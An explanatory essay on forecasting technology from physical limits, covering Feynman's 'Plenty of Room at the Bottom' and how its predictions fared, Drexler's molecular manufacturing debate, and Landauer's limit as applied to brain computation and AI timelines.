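# Forecasting technology from physical limits, from Feynman's "Plenty of Room at the Bottom" to AI

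## What Feynman argued in 1959, and how it turned out

Forecasting from physical limits means judging what technology could eventually do by asking what the known laws of physics permit. The more common method, trend extrapolation, assumes that a past rate of improvement will continue. For example, if the number of transistors on a chip has doubled every two years for decades, the forecaster assumes that it will keep doubling. Extrapolation gives dates, but it doesn't explain why the improvement should continue or where it should stop. Physical laws can help explain both, though they don't predict when the improvement will happen. Since the 1950s, writers have applied the physical method to miniaturization, manufacturing with molecular machines, the energy required for computing and, recently, the growth of an economy run by artificial intelligence (AI).

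The method yields physical limits and feasibility claims. A physical limit is the largest or smallest value of some quantity that the known laws of physics allow, whoever builds the device. For example, no signal can travel faster than light. A feasibility claim is that at least a given level of performance is possible, because a described design would reach it under those laws. Sometimes a forecaster can point to an existence proof, something that already works, such as a living cell. The numbers are usually rough, and forecasters tend to work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

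A forecaster can be right about one of three questions and wrong about the others: whether a technology is possible, how someone could build it, and when. An early and well-known case is the talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on December 29, 1959. Caltech's magazine printed it two months later as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960).

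### The pinhead and the speck of dust

Feynman asked why we can't write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. A pinhead is 1/16 inch across. Magnified 25,000 times, it would be a disc 130 feet wide, with an area of about 13,300 square feet. Each volume would get about 550 square feet, enough for about 700 large pages. So the encyclopedia would fit if its print were shrunk 25,000 times.

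The finest marks in the book are the dots in its printed photographs, each roughly 1/120 inch (0.21 mm) wide. Shrunk 25,000 times, a dot is about 8 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) across. Atoms in an ordinary metal sit about 0.25 nm apart, so the dot is 32 atoms wide and covers about 1,000 atoms. A printer could still vary the size of the dots slightly, as reproducing a photograph requires. Electron microscopes of the time could resolve details of 1 nm, so people could have read the result.

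After showing that there was room, Feynman argued that there was plenty by replacing the pictures of pages with a code and using the inside of the material as well as its surface. He supposed that the world's libraries held 24 million different books, each as long as an encyclopaedia volume, and he allowed six or seven bits for a letter. The total came to 10^15 bits, or about 6 million letters a book, which is more than most books contain. Each bit would occupy a cube of metal 5 × 5 × 5 atoms in size. All the books in the world would then fit in a cube 1/200 inch wide, about the size of the smallest speck of dust that the eye can see.

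A cube of 10^15 bits has 100,000 bits along each edge. If each bit is five atoms wide and each atom is 0.25 nm wide, the edge is 500,000 atoms, or 0.125 mm, long. This is close to Feynman's one two-hundredth of an inch, which is 0.127 mm. The guesses behind this figure have little effect on it, because a cube's width grows only as the cube root of its volume. If every bit needed a thousand times as many atoms, the cube would be 1.25 mm wide, the size of a coarse grain of sand.

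### How the argument worked

Feynman described "what could be done if the laws are what we think", in contrast to antigravity, which would need the laws to be different. Where he had to guess, he guessed conservatively. He allowed more than a hundred atoms a bit in case some wandered out of place, and his procedure for reading the pinhead used only techniques that laboratories already had. He argued that storing a bit in 125 atoms was feasible with a margin for error, and nothing in the talk suggests that this is the minimum. DNA gave him an existence proof, since by his count it stores a bit in about 50 atoms.

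He treated the electron microscope differently, because experts had a proof that its resolution could not improve. Theorems showed that lenses with steady, axially symmetrical fields could not gather electrons over a wide enough angle, and the microscopes of 1959 had already reached the resulting limit. Feynman compared that limit with the one set by diffraction. The wavelength of the electrons was about 0.005 nm, 200 times finer than the detail the microscopes resolved, so diffraction did not rule out the hundredfold improvement he wanted. He then questioned the theorems' assumptions about the lens, asking, "Why must the field be symmetrical?"

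Feynman used computers to illustrate both a true physical limit and the room physics leaves for improvement. A computer with the abilities he had in mind, built from 1959 parts, would be the size of the Pentagon. The speed of light would limit how fast it could run, since a signal would need about a microsecond to cross the building, so a faster computer would have to be smaller. He saw nothing in physics to prevent wires 10 to 100 atoms thick and circuits a few thousand ångströms across (an ångström is 0.1 nm). With millions of times as many elements, Feynman thought, computers could "make judgments" and choose better methods of calculation than the ones people gave them. His example was recognizing faces. No machine at the time could tell that a photograph showed a man, let alone recognize the same man in different light or from a different distance. The brain does this easily, which he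 attributed to its far greater number of microscopic elements.

### What proved possible

Correctors add lenses whose fields lack the symmetry that the theorems assume. They brought the resolution of electron microscopes below 0.05 nm, according to Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Electron ptychography achieves atomic-resolution limits set by lattice vibrations*. Chen and colleagues improved on this with ptychography, in which a beam steps across the sample, a detector records the whole pattern of scattered electrons at each step, and software works out which structure would have produced all the patterns. On a crystal 21 nm thick, the instrument's blur was about 0.016 nm. The heat motion of the atoms caused more blur than that, so sharper optics would now add little to such a picture. By that measure, resolution has improved about sixtyfold since 1959, somewhat short of Feynman's hundred.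 The review *Electron Ptychography* (2025) describes a later experiment that got below 0.05 nm without a corrector. The theorems still hold for the lenses they describe, but microscopists got around them by changing the lenses and by no longer relying on lenses alone to form the image.

The benefit he expected from this came more slowly. He said biologists would be able to "just look at the thing" and read the order of bases in DNA. But he had calculated what the instrument could do without accounting for damage to the sample. In practice the electron beam damages biological molecules before it has shown their finest detail. Much of structural biology therefore came from X-ray diffraction, as the physicist Richard Jones pointed out in *Re-reading Feynman*, a series of posts on the blog Soft Machines from the mid-2000s. Freezing the molecules and averaging over many copies has since overcome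 much of this limitation.

In 1969 two specialists in information technology, Marvin Freiser and Paul Marcus, dismissed the idea of storing information in a few atoms as "completely vacuous so far as the real world is concerned" (quoted by the anthropologist Christopher Toumey in *Apostolic Succession*, 2005). In 2002 Bennewitz, Crain and colleagues reported in *Atomic Scale Memory at a Silicon Surface* that they had stored bits at room temperature as the presence or absence of single silicon atoms. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which passes a tiny current between a fine needle and a surface and can both map and move atoms. Atoms placed too close together affected one another, and the smallest cell that kept them independent measured five atoms by four. They wrote that Feynman's spacing was "right on the mark". They also estimated that each atom would jump out of place about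 once in two or three years, which is stable enough for an experiment but not for long-term storage.

Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues built a larger memory in *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory* (2016). They covered copper with a layer of chlorine atoms and stored each bit by sliding a gap in that layer one way for a 0 and the other way for a 1. They wrote a 1,016-byte passage from Feynman's talk at a density of 0.78 bits per square nanometre, about a thousand times that of the hard disks of the day. A single layer of Feynman's five-atom cubes would hold 0.64, so in two dimensions the experiment exceeded his figure. The experiment took place in a vacuum chamber, and the gaps stayed in place only up to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

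It was also very slow. Kalff and colleagues took about two minutes to rewrite a block of 64 bits. At that rate, one needle would need some 60 million years to write Feynman's 10^15 bits. Reading them all once would take 32 years, even at the megabit per second that Kalff and colleagues thought attainable. This is partly because a smaller bit gives a weaker and noisier signal, so the needle has to stay over it longer. Feynman's calculation for his cube considered only density, but Bennewitz and colleagues therefore expected practical storage to balance density against speed and settle well short of the atomic limit.

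He did better on computers. Consumer products had already met his target for the size of circuits by the mid-2000s, as Soft Machines noted. The finest wires in today's most advanced chips are about 10 nm wide, or some 40 atoms, which is within his range of 10 to 100. A six-transistor memory cell measures roughly 1,500 ångströms on a side. The largest processors have more than 100 billion transistors, compared with tens of thousands in a big computer of 1959, so the number has also grown by the factor of millions he described.

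Machines can also recognize faces, and phones now do so to unlock for their owners at varying distances and in varying light, which is the test Feynman described. He was partly right to focus on the number of elements, because the neural networks that do this need more computation than any machine of his time could supply. Researchers also had to find a way to train the networks on large collections of photographs. The brain had shown Feynman that recognizing faces was possible, but his talk gave no hint of how a machine might learn to do it.

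### The route and the dates

Feynman proposed building small machines by starting with the remote-controlled hands that workers use to handle radioactive material. An operator would use them to build quarter-size hands and tools, then use those to build a set at one-sixteenth size. Six such steps reach about 1/4,000 scale. He had picked that scale by asking how far a car could shrink before its tolerances, about 4/10,000 of an inch, came down to ten atoms. If each set of hands made ten copies of the next, six steps would also produce a million tiny lathes. He calculated that a billion of them would use less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe, which is also correct, since a billion divided by 4,000 cubed is 1.6 percent.

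Almost nobody tried Feynman's scheme. Teague, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, considered it as a thought experiment in *1/N Feynman Machines as a Path to Ultraminiaturization*. Industry reached the same sizes in a single step with photolithography, which projects a pattern onto a surface and etches it in. To position things more finely still, physicists used piezoelectric crystals, which change length very slightly under a voltage. One of these crystals moves the needle in a scanning tunnelling microscope. The best material for the purpose had been on sale since 1952, according to Soft Machines, and the inventors of the integrated circuit filed their patents in 1959. So the ingredients of the better routes already existed when Feynman spoke. He came close to one of them himself when he briefly suggested that circuits might be built up by evaporating layers of metal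 and insulator, before he moved on to the hands "just for amusement".

In a second talk in 1983, which Toumey describes in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (2008), Feynman doubted that the shrinking hands were "a sensible technique" and called his earlier prediction about very small machines misguided. Some of his remarks on how such machines would behave have held up better than his plan for making them. He had warned that oil would become too thick at small scales and suggested letting bearings run dry. In 1994 the Japanese company Nippondenso built a working electric car the length of a grain of rice. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), report that a trace of lubricant on its wheel bearings made it seize up. Its builders assembled the 24 parts by hand with a micromanipulator, and each car cost more than a full-size luxury model.

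The one firm date in the talk was wrong by decades. Feynman suggested that within ten years the 120,000 volumes in Caltech's library could fit on a single library card. The area is about right, since at 24 volumes to a pinhead the collection needs 5,000 pinheads, or about 20 square inches, and a standard card has 15. By his own estimate of the bits required, the coded text comes to about 0.6 terabytes, and memory cards of that capacity went on sale in the 2010s. He expected arranging individual atoms to take longer, leaving it to "the great future", but it came first. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. The work was very slow and on a very small scale, and making chemicals to order in this way, which Feynman also thought possible in principle, has advanced little since.

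### The two prizes

Feynman ended by offering $1,000 for an electric motor that would fit in a cube 1/64 inch (0.4 mm) on a side, and another $1,000 for a page of a book reduced 25,000 times. He did not expect either prize to go unclaimed for long.

In November 1960, eleven months after Feynman's talk, an engineer in Pasadena named William McLellan brought a microscope to Feynman's laboratory in a grocery carton and showed him a motor with 13 parts that weighed 250 micrograms. Caltech's magazine, Engineering and Science, reported that McLellan had built it during two and a half months of lunch hours, using a microscope, a watchmaker's lathe and a toothpick. Feynman had never set up the prize, but the motor was what he had asked for, so he sent a personal check. He had also offered a prize for tiny writing, but he had since married and bought a house, and in a letter that Time quoted in *The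 Feynman Awards* he told McLellan, "Don't start writing small."

Feynman offered the motor prize in the hope of prompting a new manufacturing technique, but he set the size limit too large. A patient craftsman could just manage to build a motor within a 0.4 mm cube using existing tools, so the winner needed no new method, and his success was no evidence that the shrinking hands or anything like them would work. To force a new technique, Feynman would have had to ask for a motor much smaller than anyone could make with tweezers and a lathe.

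The page of print did require something new, and nobody produced it until November 1985. Tom Newman, a graduate student at Stanford, wrote the opening page of *A Tale of Two Cities* in a square 5.9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) on a side. According to Engineering and Science's *Tiny Tale Gets Grand* (1986), he scanned a fine electron beam across a thin plastic membrane and dissolved the parts that the beam had exposed. Enlarged 25,000 times, the square would be about 15 cm wide, the width of a normal page. In his letter of congratulation, Feynman calculated that the whole encyclopaedia would now fit in a square less than 2 mm wide, the size of the head of a small pin. His talk had suggested writing with electron beams, so he was right about the method as well as the possibility. Newman's doctoral work was on electron-beam methods for making chips, and the US Army paid for it,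 according to *Feynman's incentive prizes* (2011) by his supervisor, Pease. The prize gave Newman a reason to demonstrate the technique on a page of text.

### Whether the talk started nanotechnology

Many accounts credit the talk with founding nanotechnology, the engineering of structures at the scale of nanometres. Toumey tested this by counting citations of the talk, and found three in the 1960s, four in the 1970s, and fewer than ten a year until 1992. By then physicists had invented the scanning tunnelling microscope and the atomic force microscope, and Eigler and Schweizer had moved their xenon atoms.

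Toumey also wrote to the scientists responsible. Heinrich Rohrer, who invented the scanning tunnelling microscope with Gerd Binnig, answered that neither of them had heard of the talk until a couple of years after their first publication. Binnig had still not read it. Eigler had read it as a student and looked it up again within weeks of first moving atoms, but he told Toumey that it had not influenced the technical side of his work. Four other prominent researchers said it had no influence on their work.

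Neither kind of evidence is perfect. People do not always remember what influenced them, and the citation index had gaps. It missed a 1979 article in *Physics Today* that discussed the talk at some length, which is how the engineer K. Eric Drexler, later the talk's chief promoter, first learned of it. The talk also did influence some people, including Newman and McLellan. But the counts and the letters both indicate that the field arose without the talk and adopted it afterwards. Feynman's son Carl said this conclusion seemed "completely true" when Toumey put it to him.

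This neglect makes it easier to judge the method. If the inventors had worked from Feynman's text, its successes might show only that a famous physicist could persuade people to try things. But chipmakers shrank their circuits because smaller circuits sold, and according to their colleague Calvin Quate, Binnig and Rohrer just wanted a better way to examine tiny defects in oxides. Both groups ended up working at sizes that Feynman had calculated decades earlier, mostly from the spacing of atoms in a metal.

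## Drexler's exploratory engineering and the dispute over molecular manufacturing

Eric Drexler turned the kind of reasoning behind Feynman's calculations for a single talk into a method, which he called exploratory engineering. He applied it mainly to atomically precise manufacturing (APM), in which molecular machines would build products with each atom in a specified place. He proposed an early version in a 1981 paper, popularized it in the book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

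### Rules for designing what nobody can build yet

An exploratory engineer designs something that nobody can make yet, to learn what a later technology could do. Drexler set out his rules for this in Appendix A of *Nanosystems*, and Chris Phoenix quotes several of them in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. The designer may use only well-tested science, so Drexler rejects any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than those that accepted physics describes. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, Nick Szabo (1994) gave two examples of what this rule excludes: wormholes, which rest on physics that is too new, and good long-range weather forecasts, which would need a scientific discovery as well as better engineering.

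The designer also looks for designs that are easy to analyze, even if others would perform better. For example, Drexler's 1981 paper argued that engineers could design new proteins even though chemists could not yet predict how natural ones would fold from their amino acid sequences. His reason was that engineers can choose which proteins to work with. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences. If only one in 10^700 folded predictably, that would still leave 10^600 to choose from. Drexler was right that design could come first. In 2003, biochemists designed a protein with a fold unknown in nature, 17 years before the AI system AlphaFold 2 could reliably predict the shapes of most natural ones.

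Finally, the designer leaves wide margins for error and makes only feasibility claims, which Drexler described as "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". For example, because diamond exists, the greatest possible tensile strength is at least that of diamond, even if the true maximum is unknown.

The method gives no dates, and Drexler explained why in a 1995 paper reprinted in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006). Physical law can show that some proposals are feasible and others infeasible, and it leaves the rest undecided. These possibilities, he wrote, "have nothing to do with time or prediction", except that whatever lies beyond present technology can only come later. To predict when someone will build a device, a forecaster would have to predict what people will choose to fund and try, which Drexler thought nobody could do in detail.

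### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

Drexler's favorite precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published an analysis of rocket spaceflight in 1903. Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance systems, as the website Fourmilab points out in a review of Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* (2013). But he could show that no physical law ruled them out.

A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards. If the exhaust leaves at speed v, and burning the fuel reduces the rocket's mass from m₀ to m₁, the gain in speed is

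Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁)

The rocket must therefore start out e^(Δv/v) times as heavy as it ends up. A low orbit requires a speed of about 7.8 km/s, and overcoming gravity and air resistance on the way up takes roughly another 1.6 km/s, so Δv is about 9.4 km/s.

Burning hydrogen in oxygen releases about 16 million joules per kilogram of water formed. If all that energy went into motion, the exhaust would travel at about 5.7 km/s, which is a physical limit for this fuel. The space shuttle's main engines reached about 4.4 km/s. At that speed the mass ratio is 8.5, so fuel and oxygen must make up 88 percent of the rocket's mass at takeoff. Fitting the tanks, engines and cargo into the remaining 12 percent is hard, but a rocket built in stages can drop its empty tanks on the way. Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of such rockets in 1929.

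The exhaust of a simple gunpowder rocket, by contrast, leaves at about 0.8 km/s, so the mass ratio is about 130,000. Each kilogram that reached orbit, including the casing, would need 130 tonnes of powder. Anyone extrapolating from the fireworks and military rockets of 1903 would have concluded that orbit was out of reach.

Sputnik reached orbit in 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's article, on a rocket that burned kerosene instead of the hydrogen he had proposed. He was right that spaceflight was possible, but no one could have calculated the date from his equation. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler explained that engineers in the early 20th century could not yet make large, light metal structures, although they could already estimate their strength and weight.

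The precedent makes APM look somewhat more plausible than it should. Tsiolkovsky's design relied on burning hydrogen in oxygen, which chemists had been doing for more than a century when he wrote, but nobody had yet performed the basic operation of Drexler's factory.

### The claims in *Nanosystems*

That operation is mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. Chemists usually let molecules collide at random in a solution, and some always react in the wrong way. A yield of 90 percent is good for one step, but after 200 such steps a tonne of ingredients would leave less than a milligram of product. Drexler proposed holding each reactive molecule on the end of a stiff tool and pressing it against the chosen spot, so that it would touch nothing else. In *Engines of Creation* he had imagined tiny "assemblers" that copied themselves. By *Nanosystems*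 he considered these needlessly complicated and had replaced them with machines fixed in place inside a desktop factory.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that reviewed APM in the mid-2010s, reproduces the book's list of claims. Machines would position reactive molecules to about 0.1 nm, and each would perform more than a million operations a second. A factory would assemble a 1 kg object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, and the factories could double their number in the same time. Freitas and Merkle describe the design as ten stages, with larger machines joining larger parts at each successive stage.

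Biology already achieves some of this. A fast enzyme completes a reaction in about a microsecond, and some bacteria double in 20 minutes. But the ribosome, which builds proteins from genetic instructions, adds only about two amino acids a second in human cells, according to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022). No known biological machine both follows instructions and performs close to a million steps a second.

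The claim about positioning rests on a short calculation. Heat makes every part of a machine tremble. If a restoring force of stiffness kₛ holds the tool in place, the average square of its displacement is

σ² = kT/kₛ

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules, so a stiffness of 5 newtons per metre gives a typical displacement of 0.03 nm. The sites on a diamond surface are 0.25 nm apart. The tool is therefore less likely to be over the neighboring site than over the right one by a factor of e^(−d²kₛ/2kT), where d is the distance between them. This comes to about 4 × 10^-17, comfortably within the 10^-15 that Drexler claimed.

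Drexler thought a stiffness of more than 10 was feasible, since he estimated the stiffness of a diamond cube 1 nm wide at about 500. At a stiffness of 10, the factor falls to about 10^-33, but at 1 it would be one in 2,000, far too high for a product with billions of atoms. Because the calculation depends on stiff materials, he favored diamond and similar solids. It also assumes that the molecule will react as intended once it reaches the right place.

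A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms. A machine that adds a million atoms a second will add 10^10 in 10,000 seconds, so building a kilogram in that time takes 5 × 10^15 machines. The robot arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, according to Jacob Rintamaki's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024). Arms for all those machines would together weigh only 0.4 grams, which leaves plenty of room in a desktop factory for conveyors, power and cooling.

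Drexler's 1995 paper shows why the machines could run slowly and still be productive. He considered many arms, each 100 nm long, that together weigh as much as one arm a metre long. At ten million cycles a second, they would lose 100 million watts to friction. The loss falls with the square of the speed, so slowing the arms by a factor of 1,000 cuts it to 100 watts. They would still process 10,000 times as much material per second as the metre-long arm. He noted that the figures left out everything else a working factory would need.

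### Smalley and the fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers" (quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded). Several atoms move together in a chemical reaction, and Smalley supposed that a machine would need a finger to control each one. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit, since they are made of atoms themselves, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

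Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that his machines, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither had nor needed such fingers. They would position whole molecules, whose bonds would hold the atoms in place until the reaction. Smalley conceded that enzymes do precise chemistry but objected that they need water, and so could never make silicon or steel. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and mechanical arms, not enzymes, to bring the reactants together. If one reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose a different reaction.

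In his last letter, published with the others in Rudy Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Smalley said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work this way.

Smalley's objection about fingers fails because it concerns a machine that Drexler never proposed. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes work only in water; the chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown otherwise in 1984. His point about the short list is much stronger. Drexler's calculation shows that a tool can reach the right site, but it doesn't show that the molecule will then form the right bond, which is a separate question of chemistry.

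A short list of reactions might be enough, though, since a lower bound requires only one set that can build useful machines. Freitas and Merkle proposed such a set in 2008, with nine molecular tools for building diamond, and checked the reactions with quantum-mechanical calculations. Rintamaki found no published experiment that directly followed up on their proposal.

### Whether cells support the case

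Richard Jones, the physicist who wrote about Feynman's talk on his blog, Soft Machines, accepts that working molecular machines are possible, because cells are full of them. His post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* also says that Drexler's *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors and breaks no physical laws. But the machines in cells are soft and wet and make use of the constant jostling of the molecules around them, and Jones doubts that rigid, diamond-like machines would work as well. He thinks Drexler's supporters underestimate the effects of strong surface forces and random thermal motion, especially at room temperature. He also objects that many vital components in the book are "black boxes", with a function but no detailed design.

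Drexler had anticipated part of this in 1981. He argued that evolution can reach only what small steps lead to, so the absence of a machine from nature doesn't show that it is impossible. If it did, bone would have to be a better material than graphite composite, and wheels would be useless. This fairly answers the objection that nature would have built such machines if they worked. But the further a design departs from biology, the less biological evidence supports it, and the more it depends on calculation alone. Birds proved that flight was possible, as Works in Progress points out, but machines that imitate them fly much less well than airplanes.

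The calculations address some of Jones's worries better than others. Drexler's estimate of positioning errors already includes thermal motion. Surfaces are a harder problem because the atoms on many bare surfaces rearrange, which would upset any plan for adding to them one site at a time. In a comment on Jones's post, the physicist Philip Moriarty called hydrogen-coated diamond one of the few exceptions. He thought Drexler had chosen well, but told Open Philanthropy that the method would probably work for only a limited range of materials.

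### The National Research Council's assessment

A committee of the US National Research Council examined molecular manufacturing in 2006, after Congress asked for a review of the country's nanotechnology program. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee spent four pages on it and identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. But the committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments to test the models.

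Drexler welcomed this as an informed judgment, and in a 2013 article for the Oxford Martin School he called the assessment favorable. His reading is too generous, since the committee left the question open. He could reply that he was setting a lower bound and never tried to predict what people would eventually attain. But his lower bounds include error rates and speeds, which are among the quantities the committee did not trust anyone to calculate.

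### When it might arrive

The economist Robin Hanson accepts nearly all of Drexler's physics. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, he objects that Drexler writes as if APM will arrive suddenly, and perhaps soon, without arguing for either. A mature factory could make things very quickly, but that doesn't mean people will learn to build one quickly. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to APM in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no sign of acceleration, and so had one to three centuries to go.

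If progress is steady, his percentages actually imply about 60 to 240 more years. The estimate extrapolates a trend toward an end point set by physics, and its accuracy depends on his guess about how far the field has come. One reader objected that it assumes human minds will do the work.

Drexler has been less consistent about timing than about physics. In the 2013 article he wrote that the path "will not be short". But he and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a form of APM powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. Jones, Moriarty and the neurotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer.

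### What experimenters have built

The xenon atoms that spelled "IBM" in 1990 showed that a machine could put single atoms where an operator wanted them, but those atoms were only weakly bound to very cold metal. Mechanosynthesis requires making and breaking strong bonds. In 2003 a Japanese group took a step toward this with an atomic force microscope, which senses the force between its needle and a surface. Working in a vacuum at 78 kelvin, they used only mechanical force to lift single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put others back. Rintamaki considers this one of the most important experiments in the field.

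Progress after that was slow. Around 2005 Moriarty wrote that nobody had demonstrated a single reaction step of the kind *Nanosystems* describes, and that he knew of no group trying to. He later won a British government grant to work on it himself. In 2014 researchers moved atoms on and off a surface without changing the needle's tip in between. Rintamaki lists five milestones: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. By 2024 experimenters had reached the first and were working toward the second.

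The biological route has gone better. In 1981 Drexler proposed to start with designed proteins, use them to make machines that work in water, and use those to build tougher machines that work without it. He wrote that anyone who thought this impossible would have to believe that people would never learn to design proteins, that complex machines could not be made of protein, or that protein machines could not build the tougher kind.

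AI has largely removed the doubt about whether proteins can be designed. Programs now propose amino acid sequences for proteins with a chosen shape. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and in 2025 his laboratory reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a reaction in several steps. Cells had already shown that protein machines can be complex, and the ability to design new proteins makes the start of Drexler's route much more credible than it was in 1981.

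Jones doubts the last step, from soft machines to hard ones, and designing better proteins does not by itself show how to take it. Marblestone and others have suggested an intermediate machine, a molecular 3D printer with a scaffold of folded DNA that would position small synthetic building blocks.

### What the slow progress counts against

The lack of results since 1992 is only weak evidence against APM's feasibility, because so few people have tried. The US nanotechnology program received more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 budget, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort toward APM anywhere. If laboratories had tried the reactions on Freitas and Merkle's list and the reactions had gone wrong, that would be much stronger evidence. Still, the neglect may itself reflect the difficulty of the work. Drexler blames it on confusion about whether APM is possible and how to pursue it, while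 Jones thinks progress has been slow mainly because the science is hard. If Jones is right, some researchers stayed away because they could see how hard it was.

The record is stronger evidence against building diamond directly with microscope needles, since two decades of occasional work after the 2003 experiment produced no three-dimensional structure. It is much weaker evidence against the route through proteins, where the tools have improved greatly.

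The absence of a working molecular fabricator counts most against the early predicted dates. In the mid-2000s the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology said one was plausible "within a decade", but none appeared. Drexler's own ten-year estimate depended on funding and agreement that never came, so nobody has tested it.

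## Energy limits on computing, applied to brains and chips

Feynman and Drexler mostly used physics to argue that more was possible than people thought. Physics can also rule things out, and AI forecasters have used it this way to ask how much computing a brain could be doing and how far chips can improve. They start from Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released when a computer erases one bit of information.

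### The cost of erasing a bit

The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived the limit in 1961. Before an erasure, a bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states of the machine have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy, which measures the number of possible states, to fall. The surroundings must therefore gain what the machine loses, and they do this by absorbing heat. The least heat that will do is

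E = kT ln 2

with k and T again Boltzmann's constant and the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 / (2.97 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

### A ceiling on the brain's computation

Joseph Carlsmith used this figure in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. If one FLOP is enough to replace whatever the brain does each time it erases a bit, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is enough to match the brain.

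That "if" is the weak step, because the brain may not work like an ordinary computer. An ordinary computer that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least eight bits, so with the brain's power and temperature it could perform at most 9 × 10^20 such operations a second. But in principle a machine can do a great deal of computing while erasing very little. Carlsmith compared the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in the old one, when the old one may have been made of steel. He thought the ceiling was probably sound, but mainly because experts found the missing step plausible. He did not consider it a case of "a hard physical limit imposing a clean upper bound".

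His other estimates were far lower. For the main one, he counted the signals that pass through synapses, the junctions between neurons, and allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs for each. This gave 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and his best guess was about 10^15. The ceiling is 70,000 times the top of that range and seven million times the best guess.

The physicists he consulted expected a gap of this kind. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), Kaplan, then at Johns Hopkins University, compared the method to capping the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election at the population of the world. Jess Riedel's reason, given in *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), was that most of what produces entropy in a brain, such as the upkeep of cells, has nothing to do with computing. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, of the Santa Fe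 Institute, pointed to the elaborate machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit. A neuron in the cortex dissipates 10 billion to 100 billion times kT when it fires.

Even so, Kaplan thought the ceiling was useful for answering people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes, or that matching it would require simulating its biophysics in detail. Wolpert accepted it as a rough calculation but said a rigorous version would be a large research project, because Landauer's original formula describes a much simpler system than a brain.

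### From brains to dates

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates in a 2020 model of when AI might transform the economy. He had estimated the computation needed to run a system like the brain. Training one takes far more, because it involves running the system an enormous number of times, and Cotra estimated that amount in several ways. The simplest method multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by the billion seconds, or 32 years, that a person takes to grow up and learn a profession, which gives 10^24 FLOP. The largest estimate, about 10^41 FLOP, was for all the computing that nervous systems had done over the course of evolution. Cotra then extrapolated trends in hardware prices, spending and software to estimate when somebody could afford each amount, and her median date was around 2050.

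Physics contributed very little to that date. Landauer's limit only lowers the top of the range for one input, and the rest of the forecast comes from neuroscience and trend extrapolation. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4, with a training run on the order of 10^25 FLOP, passed the smallest total, to which Cotra had given little weight. It was still well short of a person at most kinds of work. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. Her model assumed that better software would halve the computation needed for a given performance every two to three years, but in 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months.

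### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Riedel and Wolpert thought the brain was far from Landauer's limit. Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that it is close to the limit that applies to real machines. He was interested in takeoff, the speed at which AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had said that the brain was about six orders of magnitude short of thermodynamic limits, which would let hardware improve about a millionfold after matching the brain. Cannell estimated that this improvement would take perhaps two decades at current rates, though AI designers might achieve it much faster. But if the brain is already near the limit, a machine that matches it has little room left to improve.

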